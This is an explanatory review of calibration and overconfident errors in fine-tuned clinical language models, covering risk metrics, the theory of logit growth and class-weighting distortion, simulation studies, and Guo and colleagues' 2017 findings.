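# Overconfident errors in fine-tuned clinical language models and the effect of fine-tuning on calibration

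## Clinical language models, predicted risk and calibration

A clinical language model is a neural network pre-trained on medical text, usually hospital notes or biomedical papers. After fine-tuning on notes from patients with recorded outcomes, it can estimate a new patient's risk of readmission within a month or of death. Some of these estimates are badly wrong. For example, a model might use a discharge note to predict a 0.5% risk of death within seven days for a patient who goes home and dies on the fourth day. A confident low-risk prediction for a patient who then comes to harm is a false reassurance. It is the most dangerous error such a model can make, because a low number gives staff no reason to reassess the patient.

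Death within a week of discharge is rare. It followed 0.88% of discharges in the hospital records that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *CURA*. Most predicted risks should therefore be low, and some patients with low predicted risks will die even if the model is as good as possible. Distinguishing these chance outcomes from model errors requires a few definitions from machine learning and medical statistics.

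### From a note to a predicted risk

*ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) started from BERT, a general language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and trained it on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of 58,976 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. This pre-training needs no data on patient outcomes. The network learns to fill in words hidden from the notes and to predict whether one sentence follows another. After pre-training, it has learned a good deal about how clinicians write, but it does not output a risk for any outcome.

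Fine-tuning supplies that output. The software cuts a note into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker in front of them. The network turns every token into a list of numbers, and the list at the marker's position, 768 numbers long in ClinicalBERT, serves as a summary of the text. A linear classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the logit, z, which can take any value. The sigmoid function converts it to a predicted risk between 0 and 1:

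p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 gives a risk of 50%, −2 gives about 12%, −4.6 about 1% and −6.9 about 0.1%. At low risks, lowering the logit by 2.3 cuts the predicted risk roughly tenfold.

The weights come from training on notes with yes/no labels. For each note, the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −ln(p) if the patient had the event and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted risk. If the event is death, a predicted risk of 1% gives a loss of 0.01 when the patient lives and 4.6 when the patient dies. The procedure adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole set of notes several times.

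In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe how they fine-tuned NYUTron, a model they had pre-trained on 7.25 million notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. They replaced the layer that fills in missing words with a linear classifier with random weights, then trained the classifier and the language model together for up to ten passes through the labelled notes. Every half pass, they checked the model on held-out notes, and they ended training early if its AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below, had stopped improving. They did not use the accuracy of the predicted probabilities to decide when to stop.

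Long notes add a complication, since models of this type take in only 512 tokens at a time. Jiang and colleagues discarded the rest of the note. Huang and colleagues instead split a patient's notes into n pieces, computed a risk for each piece, and combined the highest risk with the average one:

risk = (highest + average × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

where c is a constant that sets the balance. If the highest piece scores 80%, the average is 10% and n equals c, the patient's risk comes out at 45%. The formula predicted readmission 3–8% better than the plain average did. But training fits the probabilities of the pieces, and nothing in it fits the blend, so a model with well-behaved outputs for single pieces could still produce poor risks for whole patients.

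*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) still uses standard fine-tuning as its baseline, training ClinicalBERT and a related model that accepts 4,096 tokens on 49,832 intensive-care discharge notes. About 1,830 of these notes (3.7%) are labeled as deaths within 30 days. Generative models can be fine-tuned in much the same way. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Lang1, a family of models from the NYU group, by adding a multiple-choice question about the outcome after each note and training the model on the correct option.

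### Risk, confidence and ranking

In machine learning, confidence is the probability a model gives to the answer it chose. With two possible answers, the model chooses the one with a probability above 50%, so a predicted risk of 1% is 99% confidence in "no event". For a rare outcome, almost every prediction is confident in this sense, and overconfidence mostly means predicting risks that are too low.

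Hospitals seldom set the threshold for flagging a patient at 50%, though. NYUTron flagged a patient for likely readmission at a predicted risk of 7% or more, a threshold its developers chose to catch over 80% of readmissions in their validation data. A patient with a predicted risk of 8% is flagged, even though by the machine-learning definition the model is 92% confident that the patient will not be readmitted. Predicted risk is what matters in patient care, and medical statisticians use it to define calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event.

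Discrimination, unlike calibration, concerns only whether patients who have the event receive higher predicted risks than patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

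Six invented patients show how far the two properties can come apart:

| Patient | Predicted risk of death | Confidence in survival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | Died |
| B | 4% | 96% | Died |
| C | 3% | 97% | Died |
| D | 2% | 98% | Survived |
| E | 1% | 99% | Survived |
| F | 1% | 99% | Survived |

In all nine pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died has the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 1. But the predicted risks add up to 0.16 deaths, and three patients died. If the risks were correct and the deaths independent of one another, three or more deaths would occur about 3 times in 10,000. The model predicted "survives" for all six patients with an average confidence of 97%, and was right for half of them.

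Measures that depend only on ranking cannot detect this. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but puts even a woman who almost certainly has cancer below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Real models can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, though less severely. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The NICE Framingham score had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2, 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated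 QRISK2. A model can also be calibrated on average without discriminating between patients. If it outputs 0.88% for every discharged patient, it matches the average death rate in the MIMIC-IV data but is useless for deciding whom to keep in hospital.

### How to measure calibration

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, or calibration plot. It sorts predictions into groups and plots each group as a point, with the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the event on the vertical axis. A point above the diagonal means the model understated the risk for that group. Machine-learning papers often plot accuracy against confidence instead, and in those plots overconfidence appears as points below the diagonal.

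The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin of predictions, take the absolute gap between average prediction and observed frequency, weight it by the bin's share of all patients, and add up. Take 1,000 patients in three bins:

| Patients in bin | Average predicted risk | Deaths | Observed rate | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 16 | 2% | 1 point | 0.8 |
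| 150 | 10% | 24 | 16% | 6 points | 0.9 |
| 50 | 40% | 15 | 30% | 10 points | 0.5 |

The ECE is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.2 percentage points. In the bin with the most patients, the gap is only one point, but twice as many patients died as the model predicted, and these are the patients a hospital would feel safest sending home. When an event is rare, a model can understate low risks several times over and still have a low ECE. The ECE also depends on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries.

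*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines ECE with confidence and accuracy, whereas the 2024 guidance from Van Calster and colleagues uses predicted risk and event rate. If all risks are below 50%, the two versions give gaps of the same size, because confidence is one minus the risk and accuracy is one minus the event rate. They can disagree when some risks are above 50%. Suppose 500 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 75 of them die (15%), while another 500 have a predicted risk of 90% and 475 die (95%). The model understates risk by five percentage points in both groups. But all 1,000 predictions have 90% confidence and 900 of them are correct, so the confidence version of ECE is zero.

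The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. NLL, the training loss, can also serve as a test measure when averaged over patients the model has not seen. Both measures reflect discrimination as well as calibration, and lower is better. For the six patients in the first table, the Brier score is 0.46 and the average NLL is 1.63. A constant prediction of 50%, which does not discriminate between patients, would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. NLL penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does, because −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the squared error for one patient cannot exceed 1.

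Both are strictly proper scores, so only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Their raw values are hard to interpret without the event rate. A model that predicts the event rate for every patient has a Brier score of 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.0099 when 1% do. A score of 0.02 would therefore be excellent in the first setting but worse than predicting the event rate for everyone in the second.

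Medical statisticians add two numbers that show the direction of the error, which ECE and the Brier score hide. They fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own logit:

- The calibration slope is the coefficient of the logit. Its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones.
- The calibration intercept comes from the same regression with the slope held at 1. Its target is 0. A positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative value that it overestimates.

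If every patient in the three-bin example has the average risk of the bin, the slope is about 0.76 and the intercept about 0.32, so the predictions are too spread out and, taken together, too low. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) report worse miscalibration in a model for coronary artery disease, which had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. That intercept means the odds of disease were about a third of those predicted. A model that is overconfident in the machine-learning sense usually has a slope below 1, but a model whose predicted risks are all too low can have a slope of exactly 1 and still be overconfident in "no event".

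### Unlucky predictions and miscalibrated models

If a model correctly assigns a 1% risk to each of 1,000 patients, about ten of them will have the event. In hindsight, each of those ten predictions looks like a grave error made with 99% confidence, and a hospital that reviewed only those ten charts would conclude that the model was dangerous. But if none of the 1,000 patients had the event, the model would be miscalibrated, because its 1% prediction would have been too high.

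Evidence against the model has to come from counts of deaths. If the true risk is 1%, thirteen or more deaths among 1,000 patients would occur about one time in five, so thirteen deaths would not show that the model is wrong. Twenty or more would occur only about three times in a thousand, so a hospital that saw twenty would have good reason to distrust the prediction. A single death is stronger evidence against the model when the predicted risk is lower, and it would refute a prediction of exactly zero.

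This is because Carol will either die this week or survive, and the week cannot be repeated. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which half the days, picked at random in advance, are certain to be wet and the others certain to be dry. We cannot tell the two worlds apart from rainfall records. Similarly, if ten of 1,000 patients on a ward die, the outcomes alone cannot show whether every patient had a 1% risk or those ten were certain to die and the rest certain to survive. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) formalizes this limit by proving that, when no two individuals have identical data, no test on a finite dataset can verify that a deterministic model is calibrated for each individual.

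Group averages can be measured, and they can show that a model is wrong. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the mean of its members' risks. The group's observed rate can estimate that mean, but it doesn't determine the risk of any one member. Whether a model appears calibrated therefore depends on the choice of group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients had notes that mentioned metastatic cancer, and that six of the ten deaths were among those 100. The model's average prediction of 1% matches the death rate for the whole group but is a sixth of the rate for the patients with cancer, whose notes contained information that could have predicted their higher risk. This comparison counts as evidence against the model only if the analyst chose the subgroup before seeing who died, because a search through enough subgroups will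 eventually find one with a high death rate by chance.

A chart review of a single false reassurance can suggest what to investigate, such as a diagnosis the model seems to have missed, but it cannot establish that the model is overconfident.

### The claim about fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues state the common view that fine-tuning typically improves predictive performance but often worsens a model's overconfidence. For the claim about overconfidence, they cite Guo and colleagues, who studied image and document classifiers two years before ClinicalBERT appeared.

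There is good evidence that fine-tuning improves predictions of hospital outcomes. It raised the AUROC of the one-billion-parameter Lang1 model from 48%, no better than chance, to 77% for readmission, and from 56% to 96% for death in hospital. It is less certain that fine-tuning worsens calibration, since Jiang, Chen and colleagues describe the same fine-tuned model as "well calibrated".

Saying that fine-tuning makes calibration worse also requires a point of comparison, and many clinical language models have no obvious one. ClinicalBERT has no risk output before fine-tuning, and a newly attached classifier with random weights produces meaningless risks. A fair test could compare the fully trained model with an earlier stage of the same training run, or with a version in which only the classifier was trained and the language model stayed fixed. A generative model allows a more direct test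 because it can answer the same question before and after fine-tuning. Without such a comparison, a study can show that a fine-tuned model is overconfident, but not how fine-tuning changed its calibration.

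## Theory and simulation: how the training loss distorts probabilities

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper score, so training on it ought to produce calibrated risks. Suppose that 1% of patients with a certain kind of note die within a week. If a model predicts the risk p for all of them, its expected loss per patient is

−0.01 × ln(p) − 0.99 × ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is 0.056 at a predicted risk of 1%, 0.070 at 0.1% and 0.081 at 5%, and it is lowest at exactly 1%, the true risk. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model would therefore reach its lowest loss by predicting the true risks.

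Real training sets are finite, and they record patients' outcomes rather than their risks. A model can lower its training loss by fitting chance patterns in which patients died, and this makes its predictions too extreme. Many developers also give the rare outcome extra weight in the loss. This makes the predicted risks of that outcome too high, and more data does not correct it.

### Why training enlarges the logits

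Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction for one patient, let y be 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted risk is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of the sigmoid with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). Their product is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit:

dL/dz = p − y

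The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is the prediction minus the label. For a patient who survived with a predicted risk of 1%, it is 0.01, so lowering the logit would still reduce the loss slightly. For a patient who died with the same predicted risk, it is −0.99, an upward push 99 times as strong. If 1,000 patients had identical notes and ten of them died, the model would have to give them all the same logit. The 990 weak downward pushes and the ten strong upward ones would cancel out at a predicted risk of 1%, and the model would be calibrated for these patients.

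But no two patients have identical notes. A network the size of BERT, with 110 million parameters, can usually use some combination of words to separate the ten patients who died from the 990 who survived, even if chance alone decided who died. The upward and downward pushes on the logits then no longer cancel. The loss keeps falling as the logits go down for the survivors and up for the ten who died. This process has no end point, because the gradient is zero only at a predicted risk of exactly 0 or 1, which no finite logit can produce.

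The quickest way to make every logit more extreme is to multiply them all by the same number s, which the final layer can do by scaling up its weights. Let m be the size of a patient's logit before scaling, counted as positive if the prediction is on the correct side of 50% and negative if it is not. The patient's loss is then ln(1 + e^(−sm)). If m is positive for every training case, every patient's loss shrinks as s grows. So once a model classifies all its training cases correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by increasing s, without learning anything more about the patients.

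For a numerical example, take a model whose logits all have size 2. It classifies every training case correctly and 90% of the test cases. The table shows what happens as the logits grow:

| Size of logits | Confidence | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 90% | 0.327 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 90% | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 90% | 0.800 |

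The model starts out slightly underconfident, so a small increase in the logits lowers the test loss. The test loss is lowest at a logit of ln 9, or about 2.2, where confidence matches accuracy. Beyond that point, the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises. Doubling the logits from 2 to 4 cuts the training loss by 86% and raises the test loss by 28%, without changing accuracy or AUROC. Guo and colleagues recorded similar training curves in image networks.

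The same growth is more dangerous when the outcome is rare. A risk of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Doubling the logit squares the odds, giving 1 to 361, or a risk of 0.28%. If 5% was correct, 50 of every 1,000 such patients will die, but the model now predicts fewer than three deaths. By contrast, a risk of 60% rises only to 69%. If the original risks were calibrated, the doubled logits have a calibration slope of 0.5.

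Real training stretches the logits less evenly than this. Most linear classifiers add a constant to the logit, and the gradient for this constant is the sum of p − y over all training cases. When that sum is zero, the average predicted risk in the training data equals the event rate. Fitting the constant therefore tends to keep the average near the event rate while the growing weights push individual risks away from it. Predicted risks become too low for patients below the average and too high for those above it.

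### Overconfidence with plenty of data

The argument so far depends on the model being able to classify its whole training set correctly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a small model with many training cases per parameter can be overconfident too.

They studied logistic regression under conditions that favor it. Each case has d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The probability of the outcome is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of these features, with fixed true weights, so logistic regression is the correct model. They fit it to n cases without regularization, meaning no penalty on large weights. Both n and d grow without limit while the ratio d/n approaches a small constant, so there are always many more cases than parameters.

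Under these conditions, among cases with a predicted probability p above 50%, the share that has the outcome is always lower than p. By symmetry, cases with predictions below 50% have the outcome more often than predicted. When d/n is small, the size of the gap is roughly C × d/n, where C is a positive number that depends on p. Doubling the number of cases per feature therefore roughly halves the gap, but the predictions remain overconfident.

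Errors in the fitted weights make the predictions overconfident. With many features, most of the error points in directions unrelated to the true weights. This increases the norm of the weight vector, which pushes the logits too far from zero. It also gives cases with the same fitted logit different true logits. Suppose that cases with a fitted logit of 3, a prediction of 95%, have true logits that average only 2.4. If all of them were at 2.4, 92% would have the outcome. If instead half were at 1.4 and half at 3.4, the rates would be 80% and 97%, which average 88%. The average falls because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so lowering a logit by 1 changes the probability more than raising it by 1.

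Classical statistics gives a different answer because it holds the number of features fixed while the number of cases grows. Bai and colleagues point out that a fitted model is then about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. The bias toward overconfidence appears when the number of features grows along with the data. In their simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 cases, the fitted models were overconfident at every ratio they tried, and more so with fewer cases per feature. They also fitted a logistic model to 25,000 small photographs in five classes, with 3,072 features per image. It was overconfident on the real labels, and more overconfident on artificial labels that they drew from a logistic model so that the fitted model would have the correct form.

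Bai and colleagues also constructed a correctly specified model that is not always overconfident. They replaced the sigmoid with a different S-shaped curve, ½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π, and used the loss that matches it. Above 50%, the sigmoid always bends downward, whereas this curve bends upward at first. A model fitted with it was underconfident, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%. Any such curve must flatten as it approaches 1, so underconfidence cannot extend to all predictions. Overconfidence therefore depends on the shape of the curve, but clinical models use the sigmoid, so this exception does not apply to them.

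For a clinical language model, the theorem predicts the direction of the error much better than the size of the error. If developers trained only a classifier with 768 weights on the 49,832 intensive-care notes described earlier, d/n would be about 0.015, close to the lowest ratio in the simulations, which suggests a small effect. But in the theorem about half of the cases have the outcome, while those notes include only about 1,830 deaths, or 2.4 per weight. Standard fine-tuning also changes the whole network, not just the classifier.

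### Models with more parameters than cases

When there are more features than cases, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data perfectly, however noisy the outcomes are. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in a logistic model with normally distributed features. They proved that as training continues, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. The expected loss on new cases goes to infinity, and the mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant.

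The model is much better earlier in the same training run. Wu and colleagues also proved that if training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of cases grows. Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights, since it ends training before the weights have grown far. The right moment in their proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the proof shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

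A common rule is to stop training when performance on held-out data no longer improves, so the choice of performance measure matters. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split cross-entropy into two parts. The calibration error is how much the loss would fall if each output were replaced with the observed frequency among cases with that output. The refinement error is the remaining loss, which reflects how well the model tells the classes apart. For a linear model of two normally distributed classes, they showed that the refinement error depends only on the direction of the weights, which determines what they call the expertise level. The length of the weights sets the confidence level. The model is calibrated exactly when the two levels are equal, but they need not be equal when expertise peaks during training.

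NYUTron's developers ended training when its AUROC on held-out notes stopped improving. In the model that Berta and colleagues analyze, AUROC depends on expertise but not on confidence, so this stopping rule could select a point at which the logits are already too large. The theory cannot show whether this happened to NYUTron, which would have to be tested empirically.

In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found that larger models are not always more overconfident. In the work of Bai and colleagues, adding parameters also means adding inputs on which the outcome depends. Clarté and colleagues separated the two by studying a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, which can have any number of parameters for the same data. Without regularization, the network was overconfident in cases where it predicted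 a probability of 75%. This overconfidence was greatest when the network had just enough parameters to classify every training case correctly. At that size, only 50% of the cases given a 75% probability had the outcome. Adding more parameters reduced the overconfidence.

Regularization also affects calibration. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) plots the calibration of logistic regression under a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the model is overconfident in every case shown, and as the penalty grows, it becomes underconfident. In the two-layer network, Clarté and colleagues found that the penalty that gave the best accuracy still left the model overconfident, while the one that gave the lowest test loss brought it much closer to calibration. Whether a large model is overconfident therefore depends on how its developers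 trained and tuned it, not only on its number of parameters.

Most of this theory assumes that the two outcomes are about equally common. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out what changes when one is rare. In one simulation, they trained a linear classifier on 10,000 cases, 15% of them from the rarer class, with 4,000 features per case. On new cases, the scores of the two classes formed overlapping bell curves. On the training cases, the scores did not overlap, because the classifier had moved every case that would have fallen in the wrong place to the edge of its own side. This happened to more than half of the rarer class. Most of the overfitting occurs in the rarer class because fitting a few cases takes little of the model's flexibility.

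Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They used a frozen BERT model to turn each of 6,377 film reviews into 768 features, and trained only a linear classifier. About 2% of the reviews, or some 130, were negative. The classifier separated the training reviews perfectly, so freezing the language model does not rule out memorization when the outcome is rare. A model of hospital deaths with the same problem would clearly separate the scores of past patients who died from those of patients who survived, but the scores of new patients would overlap, and many of those who went on to die would have scores typical of survivors.

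### How class weighting raises every risk

If 0.88% of patients die within a week of discharge, a model that always predicts survival is 99% accurate. At the usual 50% threshold, even a well-calibrated model may flag almost nobody. Developers often respond with class weighting, which multiplies the loss for every patient who had the event by a weight w greater than 1. Wang and colleagues did this in *CURA*.

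For a group of patients with true risk q, the expected weighted loss is −wq × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to the logit is (1 − q)p − wq(1 − p), and setting this to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

When the training loss gives patients with the event a weight of w, the predicted odds are w times the true odds, so the logit is too high by ln(w). The usual "balanced" weight is the number of patients without the event divided by the number with it. At an event rate of 0.88%, this weight is 99.12/0.88, or about 113, and the logit is too high by 4.7. A patient with the average risk of 0.88% gets a predicted risk of 50%.

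The effect is very different from that of overgrown logits:

| True risk | Predicted risk if the logit doubles | Predicted risk with balanced weights (w ≈ 113) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 0.88% | 0.008% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 86% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 97% |
| 60% | 69% | 99% |

A larger training set reduces overfitting but does not remove the distortion from class weighting, because the weighted loss has its minimum at the wrong probabilities. This distortion leaves the AUROC unchanged.

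Other ways of balancing the data have a similar effect. Random oversampling duplicates patients with the event until the two groups are equally large, which is equivalent to giving those patients a larger weight. Random undersampling discards patients without the event, which shifts the odds by the same factor but leaves less data for training. SMOTE creates synthetic patients with the event by taking points between existing ones. This changes these patients' characteristics as well as their number, so its effect is not a simple shift.

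### Simulations and patient data

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested these three methods with logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios, one for each combination of event rate (30%, 10% or 1%), training set size (2,500 or 5,000 patients) and number of predictors (3, 6, 12 or 24). The true model had an AUROC of about 0.75 in each scenario. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted models with and without resampling, and tested them on 100,000 new patients.

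Models trained on the original data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03, close to the target of 0. After resampling, the medians were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds were about 90 times too high. The class-weighting formula gives intercepts of −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 at these event rates, so the simulation agrees well with the derivation, although it did not test weighted losses directly.

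Resampling never raised the median AUROC. At an event rate of 1% and a threshold of 50%, models trained on the original data had a median sensitivity of zero because they predicted a risk above 50% for almost no one. Resampling raised the sensitivity, but lowering the threshold had a similar effect without distorting the probabilities.

The simulation also showed signs of overgrown logits. Ordinary logistic regression had median calibration slopes below 1 even on the original data, as the theorem of Bai and colleagues would suggest, and resampling lowered the slopes further. The problem was worse with rarer events, smaller training sets and more predictors. In the most extreme scenario, undersampling cut 2,500 patients to about 25 with the event and 25 without, for a model with 24 predictors. Logistic regression could sometimes separate such small groups perfectly, and then its weights failed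 to converge.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian or nearby tumor, 20% of which were malignant. They trained models on 2,695 women and tested them on the other 674, using age, tumor size and the number of small growths on the tumor's inner wall as predictors. The average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. The calibration intercept was close to zero for models trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling, compared with −1.44 from the formula. At treatment thresholds of 30% or higher, using the resampled models to choose women for specialist surgery would have been worse than referring nobody, given how much harm such thresholds assign to unnecessary referrals.

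Logistic regression with three predictors is a long way from a language model, and the study left open whether more flexible methods behave the same way. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, addressed this with ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and eight types of model, including a neural network. Resampling again brought no general improvement in AUROC, and it raised the Brier score by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Their calibration intercepts allow a check on the formula for individual models:

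| Outcome and model | Event rate | Intercept from formula | After undersampling | After oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

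Without resampling, all four intercepts were between −0.20 and 0.20. After undersampling, the formula was accurate to within about a third of a logit. After oversampling, it worked for the neural network and for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, but it greatly overstated the shift in the other two models. Those two models also had calibration slopes well below 1 after oversampling (0.62 and 0.66), so their predictions had become too extreme as well as too high.

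One dataset in the study went against the trend. A random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care had a slope of only 0.11 without resampling. Undersampling raised the slope to 0.56 and the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but it also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Undersampling can thus make a badly overfitted model's predictions less extreme, but the predicted risks are then far too high.

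A plausible explanation for the shortfall after oversampling is that a flexible model can fit every training case. The formula describes the minimum of the expected loss, where patients with similar data have different outcomes and the model must compromise between them according to the weight. A model that fits every training case needs no compromise and can bring the loss of both groups close to zero whatever the weight. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, measured this gap between the expected and the actual shift in models that recommend bank products and groceries. Some of the class weights ran into the millions. In the boosted tree models, 17% to 19% of all outputs rounded to a probability of exactly 1, which erased the ranking among them. Where no outputs rounded to 1, the shift was close to ln(w). For a neural network trained on the bank data, the expected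 shift accounted for 98% of the damage to its rankings.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) also reports that calibration in tree-based models worsened steadily as oversampling increased. A class-weighted clinical language model should therefore predict risks that are too high, but the error could be smaller than ln(w) if the model was fine-tuned long enough to memorize its training notes.

### Which distortion leads to false reassurance

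Overgrown logits make low risks too low, which is how the training loss can produce false reassurance. Class weighting makes every risk too high, so on its own it leads to false alarms. The calibration slope and intercept can distinguish the two. A model with overgrown logits has a slope below 1, while a model with class weights and no overfitting has a slope near 1 and an intercept near −ln(w).

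The machine-learning definition of confidence blurs this difference. With balanced weights, a patient with a true risk of 5% gets a predicted risk of 86%, which counts as 86% confidence in a death that will probably not happen. This is also overconfidence, and it can produce a high ECE in a model that seldom underestimates risk. Lyu and colleagues report that calibration worsens as one class becomes rarer, but in that simulation they also moved the decision boundary to give both classes the same error rate. A case on the boundary then gets a predicted probability of 50% even if only 5% of such cases belong to the rarer class. At least part of the miscalibration they found therefore comes from rebalancing rather than overfitting.

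A single model can have both problems, and one can hide the other. Suppose a model trained with balanced weights at an event rate of 0.88% also has logits twice as large as they should be. A patient with a true risk of 0.1% gets a predicted risk of 1.3%, a cautious overestimate. If the hospital subtracts ln(w) from every logit to undo the weighting, the prediction drops to 0.01%, about a ninth of the true risk.

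## What Guo and colleagues measured in 2017

Researchers who call neural networks overconfident usually cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo and colleagues (2017). In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues reported that newer, more accurate networks were not well calibrated.

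Their opening example compares two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, misclassified 45% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. A ResNet with 110 layers misclassified 28%, but its ECE was 16.53% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The difference in ECE was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 3.02% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet.

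The main results cover 19 pairings of a network with a dataset. In fifteen of them, a convolutional network classifies photographs of animals, vehicles, house numbers and other objects. The other four pairings use two designs that predate BERT to classify news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. One design averages the word vectors of a document and passes the result through three layers, and the other combines the words of a sentence according to its grammatical structure.

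Before correction, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. It was below 1% for the two networks that classified house numbers and Reuters news articles, but those networks made very few errors. Relative to the error rate, their ECE was about the same as that of the networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

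To find out what had changed since 2005, Guo and colleagues varied four features of network design one at a time. To test depth, they trained ResNets with 64 filters per layer and different numbers of layers on CIFAR-100. To test width, they kept 14 layers and changed the number of filters per layer. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, even though larger networks can classify more accurately. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

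Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both high and low learning rates.

Weight decay penalizes large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose too little for good calibration, as in the two-layer network that Clarté and colleagues later analyzed. By 2015, the best ImageNet networks used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

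Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for these trends. They changed one setting at a time, which gives better evidence than comparing published networks that differ in many ways. But they tested each setting on only one kind of network and left the reasons for the trends to future work.

### How accuracy can improve while the probabilities get worse

The paper's most informative result is a training curve for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test NLL both dropped sharply. After that, NLL climbed for the rest of the run while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

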